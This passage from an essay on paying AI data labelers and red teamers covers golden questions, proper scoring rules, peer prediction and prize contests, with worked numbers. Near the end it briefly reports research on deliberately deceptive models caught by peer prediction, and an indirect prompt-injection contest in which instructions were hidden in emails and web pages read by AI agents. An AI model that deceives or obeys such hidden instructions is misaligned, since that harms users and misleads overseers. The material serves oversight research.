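Two of the nine pairs were golden, and everyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. Participants read in the instructions that there was a bonus and that the check would look like the other questions. For 45 people, the golden pairs did look like the others. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added line that identified the attention check and gave the answer to select.

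| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, people who passed | Accuracy, people who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary pair | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised questions separated good labelers from bad ones somewhat better. But with seven pairs per person, a gap of 11.1 points is less than one extra mistake, and the difference between the two gaps is less than a third of a mistake. A sample of ninety people is too small to support a strong conclusion from a difference that size.

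The experiment also can't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone was eligible for it. It is evidence that golden questions help a lab decide which workers to keep, which would also be useful to a lab that pays by the hour.

### Paying people to admit doubt

A click doesn't record how sure the labeler was. A lab could ask for a probability instead, but it then has to set the pay so that labelers expect to earn the most by reporting their true confidence. Suppose it pays q dollars for a right answer and 1 − q dollars for a wrong one, where q is the labeler's stated confidence. Someone who is 70% sure expects 58 cents from saying so and 70 cents from claiming to be certain, so everyone will claim to be certain.

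A strictly proper scoring rule is a payment rule under which the honest probability has the highest expected pay. The best-known example is the quadratic rule, which pays 1 − (1 − q)² dollars if the answer is right and 1 − q² if it is wrong. For a labeler whose real confidence is p, the expected pay is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)(1 − q²).

Its derivative with respect to q is 2(p − q), which is zero only at q = p. Someone who is 70% sure now expects 79 cents from saying 70%, 75 cents from saying 50%, and 70 cents from saying 100%. The rule also rewards effort. A labeler who hasn't read the answers does best by saying 50%, which pays 75 cents, while one who reads them and becomes 95% sure expects about 95 cents.

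The penalty for a small lie is tiny, though. Someone who believes 70% but reports 80% loses one cent on average, and experiments are needed to find out whether people respond to differences that small.

Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, point out that there are many proper scoring rules and that the theory doesn't tell a lab which to choose. They give each item an "I'm not sure" button, which the lab wants labelers to press whenever their confidence is below some threshold T, so labelers don't have to report a probability.

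With a threshold of one half and three golden questions, the reward starts at 10 cents and doubles with each golden question the labeler gets right, up to 80 cents. Skipping a question leaves the reward unchanged, and one wrong answer reduces it to zero. If a labeler has a reward of x and is right with probability p, answering gives an expected reward of 2px, which is more than x exactly when p is above one half. For a different threshold T, the lab multiplies the reward by 1/T instead of two. The threshold has to be above one half when there are only two options, because a best guess is then always at least 50% likely to be right. At T = 0.75, the reward starts at about 34 cents and grows by a third with each right answer.

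Losing everything over one mistake sounds needlessly harsh, but Shah and Zhou proved that it follows from a very mild demand. They require only that someone who gets every attempted golden question wrong should earn the minimum, which is zero here. For a labeler whose confidence is exactly T to be indifferent between answering and skipping, the pay must satisfy

T × (pay if right) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped,

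whatever happened on the other questions. Now take someone who got one golden question wrong and skipped another. Their pay is zero, so the weighted average on the left is zero as well. Since pay can't be negative, both of its parts must be zero, and a right answer on the second question can't rescue them. Repeating the argument for more questions shows that any single mistake must cost everything.

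The harsh rule also costs the lab little when people guess. If the lab instead added up a reward for each golden question, someone guessing between two options would earn 40 of the 80 cents on average. Under double or nothing, the guesser averages 10 cents with three golden questions and less than a tenth of a cent with ten. Someone who skips every question still earns the starting amount. The lab can't cut that amount to zero, because a person who was unsure of every answer would then have a reason to guess.

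Good labelers bear a lot of risk. Someone who is 95% sure of each of ten golden questions has a 40% chance of losing the whole reward if they answer them all. Shah and Zhou reply that people on Mechanical Turk do tens or hundreds of small tasks a day, so luck averages out quickly. That's reasonable for tasks worth 80 cents, but less so for one large bonus a week paid to a contractor.

Shah and Zhou tried the rule in nine tasks on Mechanical Turk, ranging from labeling images to transcribing speech. For each task, 35 workers received a fixed amount per correct answer, 35 worked under double or nothing, and 35 used a version with several levels of confidence. Under the two new rules, workers made far fewer mistakes on the questions they attempted, and the total cost was similar or lower. Skipped questions left less data, so Shah and Zhou also compared majority votes among three to eleven workers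 on the five multiple-choice tasks. In most cases double or nothing still produced fewer errors, often less than half as many.

But the workers with the new rules also had a new button, which alone may explain part of the improvement. Shah and Zhou doubted that people could fully understand the rule after a few tasks, and didn't expect moderate changes in the amounts to matter much.

### Care on easy items

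The most serious objection to golden questions is that they are easy. When nearly everyone agrees on a pair, one answer is usually plainly worse. The model of Liu and colleagues assumes that a labeler takes equal care over every pair, but a labeler could skim everything, get 98% of the clear-cut pairs right, and click at random on the close ones, which makes those labels worthless. This labeler would still pass ten golden questions out of ten 82% of the time, without knowing which questions are golden.

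The two criteria for golden questions conflict when people are closely divided on most pairs, as they often are, because the clearest pairs then can't resemble the rest. The Prolific experiment doesn't test this case, since its seven ordinary pairs were clear-cut as well.

Double or nothing has the same problem, because it assumes the lab picks its golden questions at random from the whole batch. If close pairs are never golden, a labeler who sees one can guess without risk and has no reason to press the button.

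Repeating questions partly solves this, since a lab can repeat a close pair without knowing which answer is better. A skimmer who clicks at random will match their own earlier label only half the time. A lab can also write golden questions that have a clear right answer but take work to get right. For example, a labeler might compare two letters to a landlord, one of which gives the wrong date for the boiler's breakdown in the fourth paragraph. Everyone who reads that far will agree on which letter is worse, but a skimmer will miss the error. These questions cost more than the ones a reward model picks out because someone has to write them.

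The problem is worse when labelers can use a chatbot. If a reward model chose the golden questions because it was sure of the answers, a good chatbot will probably get them right too, and a labeler can pass by copying it. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) study labelers who correct an AI's suggestions. They prove that under any pay rule based only on accuracy, including golden questions and agreement with other labelers, the pay needed to make labelers check grows without limit as the AI improves. Suppose the AI is wrong on 1% of items, and checking an item properly takes effort the labeler values at 10 cents. Checking raises the chance of a right answer from 99% to 100%, so the reward for a right answer has to be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong on only 0.1% of items, the reward has to be at least $100.

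Yin and colleagues propose planting items on which the AI's suggestion is wrong and paying labelers a bonus for catching the error. If 5% of items are planted, a $2 bonus for each error caught makes the same 10 cents of effort worthwhile, however accurate the AI is on the other items. The average cost is 10 cents per item. The lab can create the errors by altering correct suggestions, or reuse real mistakes that earlier labelers caught, which are harder to recognise as plants. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme only on simulated labelers. It also needs errors that a careful person can identify with confidence, so it suits code and factual claims better than a choice between two decent letters.

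## The case for paying labelers by comparing their answers

There is no answer key for a choice between two decent letters, but a lab can ask a second labeler and compare the answers. Peer prediction rules base pay on such comparisons. They are hard to design because most simple ways of rewarding agreement also reward labelers for ignoring the task.

The simplest rule pays two labelers whenever they give the same answer. If everyone always answers "A", everyone collects the full amount without reading anything. Game theorists call this an uninformative equilibrium because the answers don't depend on the task and nobody gains by changing alone. A labeler who switched to answering honestly would sometimes answer "B" and miss the payment.

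Paying for agreement also tempts labelers who have done the work to misreport what they found. Suppose two people judge whether a chatbot's answers are safe, 90% of the answers are safe, and each person is right 80% of the time. When one of them thinks an answer is unsafe, it is unsafe only 31% of the time, because unsafe answers are rare. The other labeler will call it safe 62% of the time. The first labeler therefore earns more by saying "safe", even if the other is honest, and the lab loses the reports of unsafe answers that it most wanted.

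### Treating each answer as a forecast

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) solved the second problem. A labeler's opinion is evidence about what the next labeler will say, so the lab can turn each answer into a forecast of the next one and pay the labeler based on the forecast's score under a proper scoring rule.

In the safety example, someone who thinks an answer is safe should expect the other labeler to say "safe" 78% of the time, and someone who thinks it is unsafe should expect 62%. The lab works out these two numbers in advance, then pays by the quadratic rule from the previous section, as if a labeler who says "safe" had forecast 78% and one who says "unsafe" had forecast 62%. A labeler who thinks the answer is unsafe now expects to earn 76 cents for saying "unsafe" and 73 cents for saying "safe".

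Miller and colleagues proved that honesty is a Nash equilibrium under this rule, so nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The rule needs only one task and two labelers. But to work out the forecasts, the lab has to know how common each answer is and how accurate the labelers are.

The first problem also remains, because if everyone says "safe" every time, each labeler earns 95 cents per task, while honest labelers average 81 cents. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, cite a proof that with one task, two labelers and two possible answers, any rule of this kind that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. They thought it reasonable to worry that such a scheme could turn people who would otherwise be honest into strategic liars.

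### Answers that are more common than people expected

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed the need for the lab to know anything in advance by also asking each person what share of people will give each answer. The scheme rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

Let x̄ₖ be the share of people who choose answer k, and ȳₖ the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. A person who chooses k and predicts the shares yⱼ earns

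ln(x̄ₖ/ȳₖ) + α·Σⱼ x̄ⱼ·ln(yⱼ/x̄ⱼ),

where α is a positive weight. Suppose everyone predicts that 20% of people will prefer the shorter of two letters, but 30% do. Those who chose the short letter earn ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.41, for their answer, and those who chose the long one earn ln(0.7/0.8), or −0.13. The second term is a fee for bad predictions. It is zero for someone who predicts the shares exactly, and −0.03 here if α is 1.

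The scheme relies on people treating their own taste as evidence about other people's. Someone who likes short letters knows at least one person with that taste, so they expect it to be somewhat more common than fans of long letters would guess. They therefore expect others to underestimate how many people will choose the short letter. Prelec proved that honest answers maximise the expected score even for people who believe they are in the minority.

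The proof requires a very large number of people to answer the same question, which labs can rarely afford. On one OpenAI project described earlier, only about 5% of the tasks went to as many as ten labelers. Later researchers built a version for small groups, but Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) write in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that people can earn its highest possible reward by all giving the same answer. Shnayder and colleagues add that questions about other people's beliefs make the interface clumsy and that people reason badly about probabilities.

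### Subtracting the agreement that takes no work

With a single task, a lab can't tell whether two labelers agree because they both read carefully or because they both always say "A". Dasgupta and Ghosh realised that a lab can tell the difference if it uses several tasks. Careful labelers agree more often when their answers are to the same task than when they are to different tasks, while labelers who always say "A" agree just as often either way.

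The score for a task is therefore 1 if the two labelers agree on it and 0 if they don't. The lab then subtracts 1 if the first labeler's answer to a second task matches the other labeler's answer to a third. Labelers don't know which tasks the lab will use to reward agreement and which it will use for the subtraction.

If two labelers are each right 80% of the time on tasks where "A" and "B" are correct equally often, they agree on a shared task when both are right or both are wrong, with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. On different tasks, each says "A" half the time regardless of the other, so their answers match with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. Honest work therefore earns 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 per task on average.

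If 90% of the true answers are "A", the labelers still agree on a shared task with probability 0.68. Each now says "A" with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so their answers to different tasks match with probability 0.74² + 0.26² ≈ 0.615. The expected score for honest answers, which is the difference between these two probabilities of matching, falls to about 0.065.

| What the two labelers do | Agreement on the same task | Agreement across different tasks | Average score |
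|---|---|---|---|
| Both work honestly, true answers split 50/50 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both work honestly, true answers split 90/10 | 0.68 | 0.615 | 0.065 |
| Both always say "A" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both say "A" at random 90% of the time | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| One works honestly and the other flips a fair coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The score also removes the incentive to hide a rare answer. In the 90/10 case, when one labeler sees "B", the other says "B" 38% of the time, compared with 26% across all tasks. Reporting "B" therefore earns about 0.12 on average, while switching to "A" loses about 0.12.

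Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that everyone working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more. This holds even if labelers differ in ability and treat some tasks differently from others. If each task also has some chance, however small, of going to a trusted labeler who is more accurate than a coin flip, honest effort is essentially the only equilibrium, even if the lab doesn't know who the trusted labelers are.

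The lab has to convert scores into money. If a labeler values the effort of careful work at 10 cents per task, a point must be worth at least 56 cents in the balanced case and $1.54 in the 90/10 case. Scores can be negative, and freelancers won't accept fines, so Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one point to every score. A coin-flipper then earns 56 cents per balanced task, and an honest labeler earns 66 cents. In the 90/10 case, an honest labeler must earn $1.64 per task.

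The score is also noisy. In the 90/10 case, an honest labeler would score zero or less, before the added points, on roughly one in six batches of 100 tasks.

In *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2018) object that the lab seldom knows how much pay would make effort worthwhile to labelers, and that comparing a labeler with one or a few others wastes most of the data. They propose estimating the true answers and everyone's accuracy from all the labels together, then paying each labeler according to how well their answers match the estimated truth. A learning algorithm adjusts the reward based on how labelers respond. Payments in their experiments varied less than under earlier peer prediction schemes, but the proof that the estimates are accurate assumes that most labelers report truthfully.

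### More than two possible answers

Labs often ask labelers how much better one answer is than the other. Suppose labelers use a four-point scale from "first much better" to "second much better", and choose each point equally often. In this example, two honest labelers pick the same point on 46% of the pairs they both label and favour the same answer on 78%.

If the lab pays only for exact matches, honest labelers earn 0.46 − 0.25 = 0.21. They can earn more by always choosing "much better" for the answer they prefer, even if they prefer it only slightly. They then match on 78% of shared pairs and 50% of unrelated ones, so they earn 0.78 − 0.50 = 0.28.

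Shnayder and colleagues fixed this with the correlated agreement mechanism. For each pair of answers i and j, let

Δᵢⱼ = P(i, j) − P(i)·P(j),

where P(i, j) is the chance that one labeler sees i and the other sees j on the same task. If Δᵢⱼ is positive, the two answers occur together more often than by chance, and the lab counts them as a match. In the example, "first much better" and "first slightly better" now match, so honest labelers earn 0.28 and gain nothing by exaggerating.

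The expected score is the sum of Δᵢⱼ over all the combinations that count as a match. Honest reports include every positive value and no negative one, so no other behaviour can produce a larger sum. Each row and column of the table of Δ values adds up to zero, so a labeler who always gives the same answer earns zero on average. So no behaviour pays more than honesty, and any behaviour that ignores the task pays strictly less, a result Shnayder and colleagues call informed truthfulness. The lab needs only two labelers, three tasks and the signs of the Δ values.

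Dishonest labelers may still tie with honest ones in earnings. In the example, "much better" and "slightly better" match the same set of answers, so a labeler who ignores the difference earns as much as one who reports it. The lab would get reliable information about which answer people prefer, but it could not pay labelers for reporting how strongly they prefer it. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) states that such ties are ruled out when no two rows or columns of the table of signs are identical. Shnayder and colleagues proved that no other score in the same family can do better if it relies only on the signs.

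They also checked how often these problems arise, using 325,523 grades that students in 17 online courses gave one another. Paying for exact matches would have been safe for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. Correlated agreement could tell all the grades apart on roughly half of the 104 questions.

A lab that doesn't know the signs can estimate them from the labels. It splits the tasks into two halves and uses each half to set the scoring for the other, so labelers can't directly influence the rule that applies to their own answers. Honesty is then only approximately the best strategy, since a labeler might still gain slightly by lying. The number of tasks needed grows with the cube of the number of possible answers, so going from two answers to four takes eight times as many tasks. Halving the possible gain from lying takes four times as many.

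### A score that needs no prior knowledge

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a score that doesn't depend on estimating anything. The lab splits the tasks that two labelers share into two groups. For each group it makes a table that counts how often the first labeler said i while the second said j, and takes the determinant of the table. With two possible answers, the determinant is

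(both said "A") × (both said "B") − (first "A", second "B") × (first "B", second "A").

The score is the first group's determinant multiplied by the second group's. Each group needs at least as many tasks as there are possible answers, so four tasks in total are enough when there are two possible answers.

With two tasks in a group, the determinant is 1 if the labelers agree once on "A" and once on "B". It is −1 if they disagree on both tasks and each says "A" once, and 0 otherwise. Someone who always says "A" always gets 0. For the labelers who are right 80% of the time on balanced tasks, each determinant averages 0.18, the same as the Dasgupta and Ghosh score, so the product of the two determinants averages about 0.032.

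A labeler can't gain by misreporting, because any rule for turning opinions into reports, such as "say 'A' half the time when you see 'B'", multiplies the expected determinant by a number between −1 and 1. Only honesty and consistent relabeling, such as swapping "A" and "B" throughout, keep its full size. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2021) describes the more general idea of paying people the mutual information between their reports and someone else's. Mutual information measures how much knowing one helps predict the other, and garbling a report can't increase it.

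Kong proved that honesty maximises a labeler's expected pay no matter what the others do, which is a much stronger guarantee than an equilibrium. If at least one other labeler with related opinions is honest, honesty also pays strictly more than any other strategy except consistently swapping the labels. But the theorem assumes that each labeler uses the same strategy on every task, that the tasks look alike beforehand, and that forming an opinion takes no effort. No scheme of this kind can reward a labeler for working hard if nobody else does, because there are no other careful answers to compare theirs with.

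The payments are also very uneven. With four balanced tasks, an honest labeler gets a nonzero score only about 8% of the time. When the true answers split 90/10, the average score falls by a factor of nearly eight, while the average for the simpler score falls by a factor of less than three.

| Scheme | What the lab must know | Smallest version | What the theorem shows about honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
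| Miller and colleagues | How common each answer is and how labelers' opinions are related | 2 labelers, 1 task | It is an equilibrium, but others may pay more |
| Prelec | Nothing | Very many people, 1 task, with predictions | It is an equilibrium and pays the most |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | That labelers do better than chance on two-answer tasks | 2 labelers, 3 tasks | It is an equilibrium and pays the most |
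| Shnayder and colleagues | Which answers tend to occur together | 2 labelers, 3 tasks | Nothing pays more, and ignoring the task pays less |
| Kong | Nothing | 2 labelers, 4 tasks with two answers | It is the best choice whatever others do |

A lab that pays labelers by the hour could also use Kong's score to decide whom to keep. If at least three labelers give informative reports and their mistakes are independent, the expected scores rank labelers by the quality of their work. A reliable ranking would require many more than four tasks.

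These theorems compare fixed strategies and don't show how labelers would come to choose the honest one. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) studies pairs of labelers who learn from what they have earned so far. It proves that, for two-answer tasks paid by correlated agreement, a broad class of such learners will end up either both answering honestly or both reversing every answer. The lab can tell which has happened if it knows which answer should be more common. Neither answer should be more common when preference pairs are shown in random order, but the lab can then use a few questions with known answers instead.

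### Bonuses and cautious labelers

Everything so far concerns the average score. Labelers care only about that average if their pay rises linearly with the score and they don't mind risk. But labs often prefer to pay a fixed bonus for scoring above a threshold, and most people dislike risk. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows that labelers can then do better by answering dishonestly.

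Suppose two labelers share two balanced tasks and the lab scores them by correlated agreement, using each task once for the reward and once for the penalty. An honest labeler who is right 80% of the time scores 1 in 23% of cases, −1 in 5% and 0 in the rest. Someone who always says "A" always scores 0. The honest labeler does better on average, but if the lab drops people with negative scores, always saying "A" is the safer way to keep the job.

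A bonus for very high scores can fail in the opposite direction, by favoring labelers who always give the rarer answer. A payment scheme called the peer truth serum pays more for agreement on rarer answers. In the safety example, agreeing on "unsafe" pays about 3.8 points and agreeing on "safe" about 1.4. An honest labeler earns the higher amount on 10% of tasks, while someone who always says "unsafe" earns it on 26%. The second labeler would be more likely to win a bonus that requires the higher amount, despite having a lower average score.

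Zhang and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger guarantee, called first-order stochastic dominance. If the other labeler is honest, an honest labeler should be at least as likely to score at or above any given mark as someone who uses any other strategy. Honesty is then the best choice for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, whatever the pass mark and however cautious the person. The researchers found that no existing scheme had this property without strong assumptions.

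One remedy is to hold a lottery in which the score sets the labeler's chance of winning a prize. If scores run from −1 to 1, a labeler with a score of 0 gets a 50% chance, and one with a score of 0.5 gets a 75% chance. Labelers can improve their odds only by raising their average score, so the earlier theorems apply again. But the lottery adds so much randomness that, for a score that averages agreement over 100 tasks, the effect of effort becomes ten times smaller relative to the noise. Splitting the tasks into groups and holding a small lottery for each group partly reverses this.

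Enforced agreement pays labelers simply for agreeing with each other, but fixes in advance how many times each answer will count. Suppose a lab collects 100 safety judgments from each labeler and sets a quota of 74 "safe" and 26 "unsafe". If a labeler says "safe" more than 74 times, the lab picks enough of those answers at random to meet the quota and scores them as "unsafe".

Under ordinary agreement pay, a labeler who always says "safe" would match an honest colleague on 74 tasks on average, while an honest labeler would match on 68. With the quota, the lab switches 26 of the always-"safe" labeler's answers at random, and that labeler's average falls to about 62. The honest labeler, who says "safe" about 74 times anyway, still matches on about 68. If the lab doesn't know the right quota and uses 50 of each answer, the honest labeler still matches on more tasks, about 54 compared with 50.

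Zhang and colleagues proved that enforced agreement has the stronger guarantee with any quota, as long as there are two possible answers and labelers' opinions are positively correlated. By lying, a labeler can only swap a task with a better chance of matching for one with a worse chance. With three or more answers, the guarantee generally fails.

They also simulated 50 labelers who each did 50 tasks, with patterns of agreement taken from real judgments about chemical compounds. Enforced agreement with a threshold bonus needed the smallest budget to get a given level of effort. Its advantage over schemes with linear pay grew as the lab demanded more effort. The simulated labelers were all equally able and responded perfectly to the incentives, so the size of the savings is weak evidence of what a lab would save with a real workforce.

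The guarantee doesn't extend to prizes for the highest-ranked labelers. Labelers' scores are related, and a labeler might improve their rank by changing how their score relates to the others, even if this lowers their own score.

### When people legitimately disagree

The safety example assumes that each answer really is safe or unsafe, and Dasgupta and Ghosh explicitly make the same assumption. But a preference question may have no correct label, which causes two problems.

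Labelers earn almost nothing on close pairs, because honest labelers often disagree on them, both with each other and with an expert reviewer. If the lab shows the two answers in random order, honest labelers average only 0.02 points on a pair where people split 60 to 40, and about 0.40 where people split 95 to 5. To make 10 cents of effort worthwhile, the lab has to pay $5 per point on the close pair but only about 25 cents on the clear one.

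A labeler can often tell at a glance that two letters are about equally good, and then has little reason to read them closely. The theorems rule this out by assuming that tasks look alike before the labeler starts work on them.

The second problem is that this method can penalize honest labelers with unusual tastes. Suppose each pair contains a long and a short answer in random order, 70% of labelers always prefer the long one, and 30% always prefer the short one. A labeler who prefers short answers agrees with a randomly chosen colleague on 30% of shared pairs and 50% of unrelated ones. Honest work therefore earns this labeler −0.2 per task, while it earns those who prefer long answers 0.2. The same labeler would earn 0 by clicking randomly and 0.2 by always choosing the long answer.

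Dasgupta and Ghosh's score pays well for a rare answer that other careful labelers would also give, but it penalizes a minority of labelers whose opinions oppose the majority's. Their theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that each question has one correct answer for everyone and that every labeler is at least as likely as a coin flip to give it.

Kong's score handles opposite tastes much better. If one labeler always prefers the answer the other dislikes, both determinants are negative on average, so their product is positive. In the example, a fan of short answers earns exactly as much as a fan of long ones. For this to work, the lab has to compare the same two people across several tasks instead of pairing each labeler with a new colleague every time.

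The disadvantage is that a labeler who deliberately reverses every answer also earns full pay. A few golden questions on which everyone should agree would catch most such people. And a labeler whose tastes are unrelated to other people's still earns nothing.

Another reply is to compare people with others like them. *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) describes a version of correlated agreement that sorts people into clusters, so it needs fewer tasks to learn how the opinions of different kinds of people are related. This is promising for a company with thousands of regular labelers, but less so for a short project, which would have too little data to find the clusters.

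Prelec's method was designed for minority views. A lab could use it for a few important questions that it can afford to put to hundreds of people, such as whether a chatbot should answer certain political questions at all. But all these schemes assume that people care about their answers only because of the pay. A labeler who wants the chatbot to share their politics may accept a few cents less to push it that way.

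As with expert review, how much the minority problem matters depends on what the labels are for. It is reasonable to pay less to a labeler who keeps misreading the lab's written policy. But if the lab wants to learn what users like, a score based on agreement would gradually drive away the people whose tastes the lab knows least about. Correlated agreement therefore suits safety flags and factual checks with several trained labelers per item. Preference labels need fixed pairs and Kong's score, or another way of paying.

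### Using peer prediction on AI models

Most of the schemes above need a fixed list of possible answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction to free text and uses it to score AI models instead of people. Several models answer the same question. Another model estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading a second model's answer. The second model's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability, because an informative answer should make the other answers easier to predict.

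The expert can be very weak. In one experiment, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using a 135-million-parameter expert and without using any correct answers. This restored most of the lost accuracy. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

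Peer prediction was also good at detecting deception by models much larger than the expert. It still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the expert's size, while AI judges did worse than random guessing against models 5 to 20 times their own size. The models tested were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so it is uncertain whether the pattern holds for the most capable ones.

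Most earlier proofs for single questions assume that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are distributed. Qiu and colleagues also proved that honesty remains approximately an equilibrium when beliefs differ, provided that there are enough participants and experts, all drawn from the same varied population. A participant then gains little from a lie tailored to one expert's beliefs, because it has to work on the others as well. The theorem covers a participant who lies alone, but not several who coordinate their answers.

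## The case for contests with prizes

Like peer prediction, a contest compares people's work, but it pays prizes to those who do better than the rest. Contests suit red teaming better than labeling because a lab learns most from an attack that only one person found.

A lab that runs a contest has to decide which entries are best, but it doesn't have to work out what each one is worth. It also knows in advance how much it will pay. When OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for flaws in a new open model in August 2025, it expected to pay the same amount for 60 entries as for 600.

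Labs also often care more about the best attack than the average one. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks from an open contest in which people hid instructions in emails, web pages and other material that an AI agent reads. The researchers then tried a sample of the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust of the 13 models, worked on the others between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable, worked on Opus.

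### How much effort a prize buys

The simplest model of a contest comes from Gordon Tullock's *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980), a paper about lobbying. Each entrant's chance of winning equals their share of everyone's total effort. If the prize is V, one entrant spends x and the others together spend Y, that entrant's expected profit is

V·x/(x + Y) − x.

The entrant raises x until another dollar of effort adds exactly a dollar of expected winnings, which happens when V·Y/(x + Y)² = 1. With n equal entrants, Y is (n − 1)·x, so

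x = V(n − 1)/n².

| Equal entrants for a $10,000 prize | Effort each | Total effort | Expected profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,500 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| 5 | $1,600 | $8,000 | $400 |
| 10 | $900 | $9,000 | $100 |
| 100 | $99 | $9,900 | $1 |

Each person tries less when there are more rivals, but total effort rises towards the value of the prize. In experiments, people usually spend more than theory predicts. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 studies and found a median overspend of 72%.

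Lazear and Rosen's *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981) compares contests with pay for measured output. Take two labelers who each produce effort plus luck, as in the linear contract discussed earlier. The one with the higher result gets W₁ and the other gets W₂. A little more effort raises the chance of winning by g(0), the probability density of a near-tie, so each labeler chooses the effort e at which

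(W₁ − W₂)·g(0) = k·e.

Only the gap between the prizes affects effort. If luck follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, g(0) is 1/(2σ√π), and a gap of 2σ√π makes people work as hard as they would if they kept the full value of their output. With the earlier figure of $50 for σ, that gap is $177. If σ doubles, the gap has to double too.

Lazear and Rosen proved that a contest can do just as well as paying for output if workers don't mind risk. But the loser may have to pay. With k at 0.02, two labelers at full effort together produce work worth $100. A lab that pays the winner $177 and the loser nothing loses money. To break even without reducing effort, it would have to pay the winner $139 and charge the loser $39. Freelancers won't accept that charge, so in practice the lab would offer a smaller gap between the winner's and loser's pay and get less effort.

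One clear advantage of paying red teamers by rank rather than output is that labs don't have to predict how hard a new model will be to break, which they can't easily do. If the model turns out to be twice as hard to break as expected, red teamers paid per flaw earn much less for the same work. In a contest, everyone faces the same harder model, so the ranking needn't change.

### One prize or several

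These models assume that entrants are equally able. In *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (2001), Moldovanu and Sela let skill vary. Each entrant knows their own skill but not their rivals', and the best work always wins. If each further unit of work is no harder than the one before, the organiser gets the most total effort by offering a single prize. If each further unit is harder, several prizes may be better, because a larger first prize would draw little more effort from the strongest entrants, while the same money could get others to try.

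A worked example shows who responds to a single prize. Let skill v be the value of the work that an entrant gets out of one dollar of effort, spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a prize of $10,000, an entrant with skill v then produces work worth

$10,000 × vⁿ × (n − 1)/n.

With two entrants, someone with the highest possible skill produces $5,000 worth of work and someone in the middle produces $1,250. With ten, the most skilled person's output rises to $9,000 and the middle person's falls to about $9. Only people in the top 7% of skill produce more with ten entrants than with two.

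Programmers seem to behave in much this way. In *Performance Responses to Competition across Skill Levels in Rank-Order Tournaments* (2016), Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti studied 2,775 contestants in 755 programming contests that randomly assigned people to groups of rivals. Most people did worse when they had more rivals, but the most skilled did better.

Moldovanu and Sela count everyone's effort, but a lab that wants only the strongest attack has no use for the other entries. Chawla, Hartline and Sivan worked out the best contest for such a buyer in *Optimal Crowdsourcing Contests* (2012). When the best entry takes the whole prize, it is worth on average at least half as much as all the entries together. In the example with ten entrants, the best entry averages $4,500 and the total averages about $8,200.

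They also found that the organiser should often withhold the prize if the best entry falls below a minimum standard. With two entrants in the example, the best minimum is $3,333, which raises the average value of the best entry from $2,500 to $3,333. With ten, the best minimum is $909, which raises the average only from $4,500 to $4,545, because competition already pushes the entrants to do good work.

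### How many people to let in

A lab may get better results by opening a contest to many people than by inviting only a few strong red teamers, even if extra rivals discourage most people. Terwiesch and Xu argue in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (2008) that a larger crowd tries a wider range of solutions, so the best of many uncertain attempts may be excellent even if each person works less.

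In a rough model where an entry's value is the effort behind it plus some luck, and effort follows Tullock's formula, going from two entrants to ten cuts each person's effort by $1,600. But if luck follows a bell curve, the luckiest of ten entrants is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.56 for the luckier of two. The larger contest therefore produces a better winning entry on average if the standard deviation of luck is above about $1,640. Terwiesch and Xu also show that the organiser can recover some of the lost effort by making the prize grow with the quality of the winning entry.

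The main evidence on this trade-off is *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (2011), in which Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani analysed 9,661 software contests on TopCoder. Programmers compete in virtual rooms to solve the same problems, and the number of rivals varies by room. The researchers treated a problem as more uncertain if it drew on several areas of knowledge, because that makes it harder to predict which approach will work.

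Contestants put in less effort when they faced more rivals, on both predictable and uncertain problems. On the more predictable problems, this loss of effort outweighed the benefit of a wider search for solutions. On the uncertain ones, the wider search mattered more, so the best solution improved as the number of rivals grew. Extra rivals also discouraged people less on uncertain problems, perhaps because anyone might get lucky.

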